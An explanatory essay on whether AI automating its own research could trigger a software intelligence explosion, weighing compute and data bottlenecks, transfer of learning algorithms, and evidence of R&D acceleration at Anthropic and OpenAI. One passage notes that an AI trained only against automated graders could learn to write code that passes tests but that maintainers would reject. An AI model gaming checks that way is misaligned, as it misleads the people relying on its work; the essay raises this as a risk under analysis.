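Research has similar chains. Imagine a project with 60 days of thinking and ten experiments of three days each, where every experiment depends on the result of the one before. Instant thinking would cut the project from 90 days to 30, only three times faster. The researchers could go further by preparing for every possible result. If each experiment has two outcomes, they could run all the versions they might need at the same time and finish in three days, but that takes

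1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023

experiments instead of ten. With a fixed number of chips, they probably couldn't afford it. A shortage of compute therefore makes the time limit worse, and good judgement helps with both, because a researcher who can guess the likely outcomes needs to run only a few of the 1,023.

### The slower loop through chips

AI could also relieve the shortage by improving chips, which it already helps engineers design, but new hardware arrives slowly. On LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov estimates that companies won't install most units of an Nvidia system announced for 2027 until 2029. AI-designed hardware would therefore contribute little within the 17 months of Chan and colleagues' example.

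A single company could get more chips much sooner by taking over those that others are using. Epoch AI finds that the leading AI developers use less than half of the world's AI compute, and that Anthropic and OpenAI could rapidly increase their shares over the next few years. If an AI company's research suddenly became far more valuable, it would have a reason to outbid other users, and perhaps the money. The assumption that the number of chips is fixed therefore fits the world as a whole better than it fits the company at the centre of an intelligence explosion. However, a company could only make this gain once, and Epoch AI argues that further growth would then require a transformation of the economy.

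In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) roughly estimated how much software, chip technology and chip production could eventually improve, leaving aside regulation and other human constraints.

| Source of improvement | Estimated room for improvement |
|---|---|
| Software | 10<sup>13</sup> times (range 10<sup>9</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>) |
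| Chip technology, current approach | 200 times |
| Chip technology, near the physical limit | Over 10<sup>6</sup> times |
| Chip production, using energy on Earth | 10<sup>5</sup> times |
| Chip production, using all the sun's energy | A further 10<sup>9</sup> times |

The figure for chip technology near the limit comes from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. One joule is enough for at most 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures, or 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations at about ten erasures each. Current chips perform about 10<sup>13</sup> operations per joule, so they could become about 3 million times more efficient. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might go further. For chip production on Earth, Davidson and colleagues suppose that AI's share of electricity could rise 100-fold and that solar power could increase total energy use 3,000-fold,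 for a combined 300,000-fold increase.

The software estimate is the least certain. It starts from Forethought's figure for training an expert-level AI, which is 10<sup>5</sup> times its figure for a person's learning. Davidson and colleagues then multiply that gap by 10<sup>4</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> to account for possible improvements on the brain, since people spend little of their lives studying and evolution had to work within biological constraints.

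Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the assumed starting point of 10<sup>29</sup> operations was too high. If developers can train models close to expert level with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the gap to the brain is a factor of 100, and the middle of the range for software improvement drops from 10<sup>13</sup> to about 10<sup>10</sup>, which still leaves room for 33 doublings. The nine doublings in Chan and colleagues' example would multiply software quality by only 512, so physical limits are much too distant to stop them.

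## Judging the limits set by human expertise and real-world experience

Physical limits leave a lot of room for better software, but AI systems also need data to learn from. Most of their training data has come from people, either as text they wrote for their own purposes or as examples AI companies paid for. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026), Tom Davidson looked for ways a data shortage could stop a software intelligence explosion and concluded that it would cause delays but not end the acceleration. Critics reply that much of what AI would need to learn has never been recorded, and that collecting it would take years.

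### Three shortages at three times

A company can be short of data in different ways. If it lacks *quantity*, it needs more of what it already has, such as more programming tasks of the same difficulty. If it lacks *quality*, its examples teach the right skill at too low a level, like a student's solution to a problem that an expert would solve better. If it lacks *coverage*, it has no examples of the skill at all. Davidson asks how much each shortage would matter before, during and after a software intelligence explosion:

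| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Already reduces the gains from pre-training | Already reduces the gains from pre-training | Companies may have to build practice tasks for many kinds of research work |
| Software intelligence explosion | Not significant | Harder to improve above human level | Little material on newly invented techniques |
| Spread to other work | – | – | Missing at first, but AI would need little of it |

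Davidson accepts that missing data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Companies have plenty of code but few records of how a good researcher chooses an experiment, and reinforcement learning on one kind of task still seems to help only a little with others. But Davidson claims that data shortages wouldn't stop an explosion once it had started.

Davidson places that start at roughly the point where a company would make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. The AI systems could still be much worse than people at learning from a few examples, but make up for it by working faster, running in large numbers and knowing more.

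### Davidson's argument step by step

The argument begins with the amount of data. Forecasts of an explosion extrapolate improvements in software, which Davidson describes as getting the same capabilities from less compute and data. Researchers can also use the same data in every experiment. With a fixed number of chips, a company couldn't keep adding data, because training on more tokens would require a smaller model.

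This step is only partly right. As the Chinchilla example shows, software can also improve by using more data, so past progress doesn't prove that models now need less of it. Davidson admits it is unclear how much sample efficiency has improved.

A huge AI workforce could find a way for AI to learn from far less data. Human learning shows that this is possible. Davidson expects some combination of better training, synthetic data, entirely new methods and better in-context learning to work. For in-context learning, Davidson imagines a model that keeps a growing store of internal "thoughts" instead of a list of words, so that it can form new concepts as it works.

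Finally, Davidson argues that a learning algorithm developed on digital tasks would also work on other jobs. AI could then learn each job from roughly as much data as a person needs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would supply

1,000 × 4/12 ≈ 333 years

of experience. That is far more than any human worker has, but far too little for a learner as inefficient as today's models.

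### Do learning algorithms transfer?

Davidson concludes that learning algorithms transfer well even though trained models don't. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, used one learning algorithm for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Quanta Magazine (2018) reports that AlphaZero beat the leading specialised program in each game. The Transformer began as a design for processing language and now also handles images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, yet people use it to learn algebra and accounting.

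That seems right, but it doesn't follow that *sample efficiency* transfers. AlphaZero's games have exact rules, so it could play millions of simulated games and never had to learn from a few slow trials. The Transformer still needs a lot of data in each new field. Human learning is the only example that is both general and efficient, but evolution tested it in the physical world from the beginning, so it can't show that an algorithm developed inside a computer would work as well outside one.

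Davidson replies that AI companies have an advantage over evolution because they can measure transfer and aim for it. They could develop a method on programming and mathematics, test it on unfamiliar games, accounting software and a few real-world tasks, and keep revising it until it worked on all of them.

A small experiment gives some idea of how transfer can fall off. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, used DiscoRL, a Google DeepMind method in which a "teacher" network learns how other networks should change in response to experience. Gaspard trained a teacher on 16 artificial games with random rules, froze it, and used it to train new players from scratch. On four more artificial games, these players closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, a standard method that people designed. On six games made for people, they did less well:

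| Game | Score with untrained teacher | Score with trained teacher | DQN | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −82 | 65% |
| Lunar Lander | −185 | 47 | 188 | 62% |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 409 | 49% |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 389 | 37% |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 9.2 | 27% |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 297 | 19% |

The last column averages 43%, less than half of what the teacher achieved on games like those it had trained on. This was a single training run on a small budget, so more training or more varied games might reduce the drop. DeepMind's own teacher, which trained on 103 human-designed games with far more compute, beat DQN on Qbert and Seaquest, though it had probably trained on versions of both.

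Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tried DeepMind's teacher on tasks with a partner that is also learning. In a cooking game, players trained by it scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 2.99 for a standard method. But in a short navigation task, the team improved while the player itself got slightly worse when tested with an untrained version of its partner, so team results can make transfer look better than it is. Both experiments also took place entirely in simulation, so they don't test the move to the real world, which sceptics doubt most.

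### Two delays that Davidson concedes

One delay begins when AI becomes better than its human teachers. Companies now improve their training data largely by finding or buying human skill. OpenAI, for instance, has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as examples. But people can't supply examples of superhuman research, so AI would have to produce them itself, perhaps by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and then training its successor to reach the answer directly. Davidson thinks this can work because setting a hard task and checking the result is often easier than doing the task, but the process uses scarce compute.

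The other delay, which Davidson calls a "paradigm tax", comes from new techniques. Today's models understand the Transformer because they have read millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs about it. The original paper alone would not have been enough. If AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist, and a model that learns slowly couldn't learn the new technique from a handful of AI-written papers. So AI could fall behind people on techniques it invented, even if it matched them on older ones.

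AI systems could write millions of worked examples of the new technique, but models often learn less from synthetic examples than from human ones, and generating them takes compute. If it took too much, the company might stay with an old technique even though the new one was more promising, which would also slow progress.

### Would each step take longer by the same amount?

Davidson argues that both handicaps apply about equally to every step. Suppose going from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI would otherwise take 4 months, and reaching superintelligence would take 1 more. If each step takes 50% longer, the times become 6 months and 1.5 months. Progress still accelerates, as in the earlier calculation with a uniform delay.

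This works if the delay is a fixed *percentage* of each step. If each step instead takes two extra months that AI can't shorten, the steps take 6 and 3 months. In Chan and colleagues' example, the nine doublings of software quality would then take

17 + 9 × 2 = 35 months

compared with about 40 months at today's pace, so most of the gain would disappear. The last doubling would take 2.5 months instead of half a month.

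A percentage is a reasonable assumption when AI makes its own data, because better software also speeds up that work. A fixed number of months is more realistic when the data comes from people or physical experiments, since a better model doesn't, for example, make cells grow faster.

The handicap could also grow. In the example, each doubling of software quality makes progress about 1.31 times as fast, so a handicap that grew by more than 31% with each doubling would stop the acceleration. Data quality might cause this if AI's work became harder to check as it moved further beyond what people understand. The paradigm tax should shrink, though, because a more sample-efficient AI would need fewer examples of each new technique. Davidson expects AI to eventually become better than people at learning new techniques, since thousands of copies could practise one at once.

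Davidson's argument is weakest on the estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort. They come from years in which companies were improving their data with human help, and Davidson thinks better data may explain a large part of the measured progress. If it explains half, and nothing replaces it, the estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to about 0.95, just below the threshold for acceleration. Davidson accepts this kind of calculation for algorithms that depend on growing compute, and says it could stop an explosion, but treats the loss of human data as a one-time slowdown.

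Either treatment could be right. If AI-made data can keep improving with more resources, the slowdown happens once. If human data was a separate source of progress that can't be replaced, *r* falls. Davidson also says *r* would rise if data has been getting steadily harder to improve as it approaches human level. Past trends would then already include that growing difficulty, and progress would speed up once it ended.

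Evidence could come from fields where the data is already near expert level. Davidson says that if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. Models have since proved theorems that people couldn't, which is encouraging, but mathematics is the easiest case because a computer can check a proof.

Davidson would be surprised if the two delays more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion. That estimate is plausible only if research needs little data beyond what AI can make and check itself.

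A commenter on Forethought's newsletter argued that good judgement about research ideas requires learning from a few recent results, because the field keeps changing. AI might therefore need roughly human sample efficiency before an explosion could start, whereas Davidson expects it to reach that level during the explosion. AI researchers could partly make up for poor judgement by testing more ideas, but their chips would limit how many they could test.

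### Skills that nobody has recorded

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, thinks even a very efficient learner would often have nothing to learn from. The main example in Reed (2026), *The Goodhart Singularity*, is programming without the internet. Programmers have published huge amounts of their work online, and Reed guesses that recreating enough of it to train today's models would take tens of billions of hours. In most other occupations, people have published advice and commentary but no step-by-step record of the work. Reed argues that training on this material is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

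Even an AI that needs only a thousandth as much data as before can't learn where no data exists. Simulation may not help, because an AI that doesn't understand a job can't tell whether its simulation is realistic. Some information also doesn't exist in advance. For example, nobody knows exactly what customers will pay for a new product until someone offers it to them.

Human beginners don't have a complete record of their future job either. They learn by doing it, and an AI could do the same. Reed answers that this requires putting AI to work throughout the economy, which is slow. An isolated company also couldn't tell which learning algorithm was best without varied real problems to test the algorithms on. It might keep raising its AI's test scores without making the AI more useful. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it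 becomes a target.

This objection is weaker for AI research itself. An AI company has real research problems, can let its AI practise on them, and sees the results. Reed also makes an exception for programming, where companies benefit from being their own customers. The essay mainly argues that automating AI research wouldn't quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything else.

In an interview for Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed made the broader claim that AI research depends on many skills that people have never written down, including how to design experiments, coordinate dozens of projects and run enormous computing clusters. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work. Collecting enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to train on them would fail, and such problems could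 add several years to a takeoff.

A software intelligence explosion doesn't need new chips, so the chipmaking example doesn't count against it. Research judgement and skill in managing large clusters do matter, but companies can record how their own staff work and can start well before AI takes over the work.

Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments (sets of practice tasks with a way to score attempts) for AI companies. He told Transformer that expert labour severely limits how quickly companies can make these environments. His company is building some that teach models to resist hidden instructions in the material they read. For this it needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and the supply is limited. Recording experts at work doesn't solve the problem yet, because current training methods can't make good use of unstructured recordings.

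This first-hand evidence about the current shortage supports Davidson's view that data could delay the automation of AI research. We can infer less from it about what happens afterwards. An AI that matched the best AI researchers could probably build many environments for AI research, but it would still need outside experts in fields it didn't understand.

### When every trial is slow

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improved through a feedback loop, as better performance gave them better experience to learn from. AlphaZero needed hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely put huge numbers of unreliable cars on the road.

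A simple formula shows why this matters, and what it leaves open:

time = (number of trials × length of each trial) ÷ trials at once

Suppose an AI needs 100,000 trials that each take a week, and safety rules allow only 100 at a time. Learning then takes 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years. If a better algorithm needs only 100 trials, learning takes one week. Davidson expects the number of trials needed to fall, and teenagers show this is possible by learning to drive in about 20 hours. The history of self-driving cars is therefore good evidence about how slowly inefficient learners improve when trials are long and few can run at once, but weaker evidence about efficient learners.

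Sample efficiency helps less when trials have to run one after another, and it doesn't shorten the time needed to prove that a system is safe. If human drivers cause one death every 100 million miles, a company has to record about 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars are at least as safe, however quickly the cars learned to drive.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations rarely write down much of what they know, so AI may have to learn separately in each one. Privacy rules and business secrets limit sharing. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say AI can't overcome such outside limits by improving its own design. This is true of privacy law and social limits on experiments, but a better design could reduce how much experience AI needs.

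Davidson thinks money would persuade many companies to share their data, but describes how negotiations could fail. In one example, three companies each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, they earn $9 together, or $3 each. If only two sell, the total is $5, but the third has something scarce and takes $4 of it. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, less than the $2 they earned before. Each company would therefore rather hold out while the others sell. Davidson still expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within a year of an explosion, partly because a company could have an AI trained on its data for its own use only.

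The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, that intelligence depends on its environment and on accumulated culture. One of his examples, quoted in Mind Matters (2018), is that the human brain has built-in expectations about having hands, a mouth and moving eyes. If Chollet is right, improving an isolated "brain" might achieve little, because much of what makes people capable lies outside it. *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, by the philosopher Neil Levy, also discusses culture and concludes that explosive growth in machine intelligence is either less likely than many think or likely to take a form that doesn't threaten people.

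AI systems can draw on culture, though, because they learn from human writing and their copies can share discoveries. Chollet's argument is stronger as a point about how culture grew, through people trying things in the world over many generations. AI systems doing research could build up their own knowledge of AI this way inside a data centre, but not of medicine or politics.

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills "over a scope of tasks", given its prior knowledge and experience. By this definition, an algorithm that learns efficiently on computer tasks may not learn efficiently elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that one breakthrough would make learning efficient in every setting. Human learning suggests that the scope can be very wide, but it doesn't suggest that a search on digital tasks would find an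 algorithm with that scope.

### Where AI can check its own work

The limits are weakest where feedback is quick, cheap and reliable. This table gives rough waiting times for different kinds of work:

| Field | Usual check | Wait for a result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A program checks the proof | Seconds to minutes | Doesn't show whether the theorem is useful |
| Programming | Automated tests | Seconds to hours | Can miss bad design |
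| AI research | Train and test a model | Hours to months | Small models and test scores can mislead |
| Biology | Laboratory experiments and clinical trials | Days to years | Expensive and noisy |
| Management | The organisation's results | Months to years | Many other causes affect the result |

Even in programming, automatic grading is imperfect. Reed cites a finding that the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. An AI trained only against the graders could learn to write code that passes but that maintainers would reject.

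In management, noise makes learning slow even when the goal is clear. Suppose a new way of running companies raises profits by 2%, while other causes make profits vary by about 20% from one company to the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would need about 1,600 companies in each of two groups. By contrast, a programmer who makes code 2% faster can often confirm the improvement in minutes by running both versions.

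AI research falls between these cases. A computer can measure a model's loss or training speed without an expert, so an automated researcher can get a lot of practice at improving them. It takes longer to learn whether an idea still works in a much larger model, and even longer to learn whether a research direction was worth choosing. Software progress could therefore accelerate first in the parts of AI research that are easy to measure. The acceleration would continue only if those improvements also helped with the rest, or if the rest mattered little.

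### An observation that would separate the two sides

Davidson and the sceptics disagree about how much getting better at learning digital tasks would help AI learn real jobs. Suppose a new method reduces the practice needed for an unfamiliar computer task from 1,000 attempts to 10. If Davidson is right, the method should also greatly reduce the practice needed for real jobs that weren't used to develop it, such as operating an unfamiliar machine or handling a company's purchasing. If Reed is right, those jobs might still take 900 attempts, or developers might need to collect new data for each job before the AI could learn it.

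A fair test would compare the old and new methods on models with the same prior knowledge. Otherwise, one model might do better because its training data happened to include similar tasks. The researchers would choose the real tasks only after the new method was finished. They would then count all the real-world experience each model used, including demonstrations and failed attempts, and compare it with the amount human beginners need.

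ARC-AGI-3 is a partial test, because its games were unfamiliar to the models but were also short and digital, with immediate feedback. A stronger test would use a job that takes a person weeks to learn, with unclear instructions, delayed results and other people who react to what the AI does.

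## Checking whether AI is already speeding up its own development

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. These figures are weaker evidence that AI progress is accelerating than readers often assume. AI can do a large share of the work without making researchers much more productive, and even a large gain in productivity can occur without speeding up AI progress by the same amount.

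The three numbers can be far apart. In an invented example, a company's AI writes 80% of its code. Writing code used to take engineers a quarter of their time, so they save 20% of their total time and get 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as much done. If labour has a weight of one third in research and compute has the rest (with an elasticity of substitution of 1), the pace of progress rises to 1.25<sup>1/3</sup> ≈ 1.08 times its old level. The company could truthfully report that AI writes 80% of its code, raises its engineers' output by 25%, or speeds up its progress by about 8%.

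### How much of the work AI does

Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Code is easy to count, but writing it is only part of the company's work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides that work into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, such as deciding what to try.

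Anthropic also reports a broader measure, the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. This excludes work in which AI helps someone who stays closely involved, so AI probably contributes to much more than 26% of the work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures running time instead. By mid-August, the company's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human labour. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, and an agent-workday is eight hours of its running time. Agents therefore accounted for 3.1 ÷ 4.1 ≈ 76% of the total hours. An hour of an agent's time can be worth more than an hour of a person's, because agents write code faster, or less, because several agents may be attempting the same repair.

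Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was only a tiny part of what agents wrote. Still, agents have clearly taken over some work. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw fewer people come, and one team stopped them altogether. OpenAI believes it now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

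### What this does for researchers

Suppose the 26% at Anthropic is also 26% of everyone's working time, and that this time falls to zero while nothing else changes. The same people can then do all the old work in 74% of the time, so output rises to

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times its old level. The gain is smaller if people have to spend time checking what AI did.

But 1.35 stops being an upper limit if AI also helps with the other 74%. If that work went twice as fast, output would be 1 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 2.7 times as high.

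The calculation also fails when cheap AI labour leads a team to do work it would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a team used to complete 100 tasks a month. People still do those 100 at the same speed, but AI now does 35 extra ones. AI's share is 35 ÷ 135 ≈ 26%, but the gain depends entirely on what the extra tasks are worth. They could be charts nobody reads, or one could find an error that would have ruined a three-month training run. For this reason, a commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers the fraction of work done by AI a fairly useless measure.

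The amount of code raises the same problem. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from this that coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. If every result needed a fixed amount of code, and coding had taken half of people's time, even instant coding would only have doubled code output. With an eightfold rise, either the company uses far more code per result or the other work sped up too.

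Kwa's conclusion, which others at METR disagree with, assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. One reason for doubt, from a Redwood Research post, is that AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. The post's guess was that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

Surveys don't resolve whether AI is already speeding up its own development. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) gave median estimates that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. But METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

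Experiments would be better, but they are hard to run because many developers don't want to work without AI. METR (2026) pays software developers $50 an hour to do some of their tasks with AI and some without. In early 2026, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were leaving out tasks that they did not want to do without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the measured speed-up is likely to be too low.

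| Basis of the estimate | Productivity compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| 26% of working time saved, nothing else changed | 1.35 times |
| Technical workers' own reports of value (METR) | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Code merged at Anthropic (Kwa) | More than 2 times |
| Anthropic staff's own reports | About 4 times |

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic has estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress in this way would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. If that gain was fourfold, researchers would need to be 40 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) disputes this and guesses that making them five times as productive would be enough. The same post mentions a forecasting model that implies about eight times, which is also the result if labour has a weight of one third, because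 8<sup>1/3</sup> = 2.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings.

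The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

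METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, it would have risen to only 1.2 times its old level without AI, so AI made progress 2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.67 times as fast. With a weight of one third for labour, researchers would have to be 1.67<sup>3</sup> ≈ 4.7 times as productive to produce that speedup, which is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. Under Anthropic's conversion, they would have to be about 15 times as productive. Either that conversion understates how much productivity speeds up progress, or METR's estimate is too high.

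Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

METR's time-horizon measurements are public, but they answer a different question. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a task takes a human expert. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, which means that it grows by a factor of

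2<sup>12/3.6</sup> ≈ 10

each year. Public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours.

This is very fast, but a constant doubling time means steady exponential growth. If growth were accelerating, the doubling time would shrink. It did shrink, from about seven months to about three, but Chan and colleagues date the faster trend from 2024, before AI wrote more than a few percent of Anthropic's code.

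### Other causes of faster progress

Progress can speed up without AI doing much of the research, as it did in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April of that year. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with more reinforcement learning. The acceleration was about as large as the one METR found at Anthropic.

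Money can also speed up progress, because better models bring in more revenue and revenue pays for chips. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. This feedback loop is real, but it needs ever more chips, so it could not drive a software intelligence explosion.

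Steady growth in compute would not by itself explain an acceleration. Compute would have to grow faster than before, or companies would have to make more progress with the same amount. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, which makes bigger training runs a less likely explanation. More compute for experiments could still be part of the explanation.

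The estimated size of an acceleration also depends on the start date chosen. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) discusses Anthropic's scores up to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026. The new trend is 1.86 times as steep as the old one if it starts with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as steep if it starts with the next model, Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was one unusually strong model at the end of a short series, and no one could tell from that series whether the jump would last.

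Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that a system can keep producing better AI with a fixed method. Even a long run of better models therefore would not show that the system's ability to make further improvements had grown.

### How near the threshold is

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining when AI alone can keep progress speeding up, without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and compute. Their threshold is about 15% more research effort per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet it, switching between them would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

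The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported came to about 9% per point. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey, would come to 4%. Both are gains in people's productivity, and labour is only part of research effort. If labour has a weight of one third, a fourfold gain in productivity multiplies research effort by 4<sup>1/3</sup> ≈ 1.6, or about 3% per point.

But these are averages over 16 points, and recent gains could be much larger. Suppose the first eight points raised research effort by a third and the last eight tripled it. The total is still fourfold, but the recent gain is

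3<sup>1/8</sup> ≈ 1.15

or 15% per point, which is right at the threshold. Studies of AI's effect on productivity rarely report it model by model, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether this has happened. When Chan and colleagues write that newer systems are "likely approaching" the threshold, they are judging the direction of a trend, and the distance left could be small or large.

(Anthropic has its own early warning threshold for automated research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers consider it plausible that the company's July models had crossed it.)

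### Lambert's case for friction

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI now helps improve AI, but doubts that this will lead to a fast takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he expects friction to use up more and more of the gains as companies add agents and compute, so that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

Lambert thinks the research that AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss, but a model with a lower loss isn't always more useful. The best researchers make many improvements work together. Lambert thinks over 90% of the difficulty of post-training (the stages after pre-training) is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at anything else.

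Large numbers of agents are also hard to use well. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents and perhaps something from 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model tend to have similar ideas, so the ten-thousandth copy adds little. People will keep arguing over who gets billions of dollars' worth of chips, although Lambert considers this a smaller obstacle.

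Lambert illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing in which the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. People who expect an explosion can reply that this part is shrinking. Saving 26% of the time makes the job 1.35 times as fast, as in the earlier example, but saving 90% makes it 10 times as fast and saving 99% makes it 100 times as fast. At Anthropic, the share of work that AI did under light supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months.

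So the argument depends on the last few tasks, and Lambert expects the intuition of the best researchers to be the final bottleneck. OpenAI's finding that agents do very little high-level planning fits this view. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. AI's intuition may therefore be improving too, although making a good decision within a project is easier than choosing which project to start.

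The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the threshold could be very close. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he concludes from METR's assessment that there are no observed bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. A "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

No bottleneck has been observed at twice the old pace, but that is weak evidence that none would appear at ten times the old pace, because removing one obstacle makes the next one matter more. OpenAI expects compute to become a tighter limit as other obstacles shrink. In August 2026, new security rules cut the chips used for reinforcement learning on its Astra models by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. This suggests that they already have more experiments to run than their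 chips can handle.

In a note published by METR, Cunningham and Whitfill take a position between the two sides. They list many ways an acceleration could fade, but they don't find overwhelming evidence for any of them and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Lambert predicted a year or more of rapid progress, so progress since then doesn't refute the argument. Whether progress looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Exponential growth in software efficiency already looks like a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so Lambert's forecast is more useful as a prediction that the line will stop getting steeper.

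### Measurements that would tell them apart

Several measurements would help, and AI companies could make most of them now. The first row of the table tests the threshold directly.

| Measurement | If the loop is getting stronger | If friction is winning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in research effort per index point, from teams randomly given older or newer models | Rises above 15% | Stays well below 15% |
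| Yearly gain in training efficiency, tested at a fixed compute budget | Keeps getting larger | Levels off or shrinks |
| Extra progress from doubling the number of agents on the same chips | Holds up as numbers grow | Soon falls towards zero |
| Share of successful research ideas that came from AI | Catches up with AI's share of code | Stays low while AI writes nearly all the code |
| Human interventions in tasks that take a person a week or more | Become rare | Remain common |
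| Slope of the capability index across all developers | Keeps getting steeper after 2026 | Stops getting steeper |

Randomly assigning whole research teams takes a lot of resources, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers instead how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. They also want companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Without those figures, outsiders can't separate AI's contribution from the effect of a bigger budget.

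A company could also test the point Liu and colleagues raise by giving an older and a newer AI system the same small model to improve, with the same chips, data and deadline, and no human help. If the newer system produced a clearly better model, it would be better at improving AI, and the company's growing budget could not explain the difference. Repeating the test with each generation would show whether the advantage was growing, and the company could publish the results without revealing how either system improved the model.
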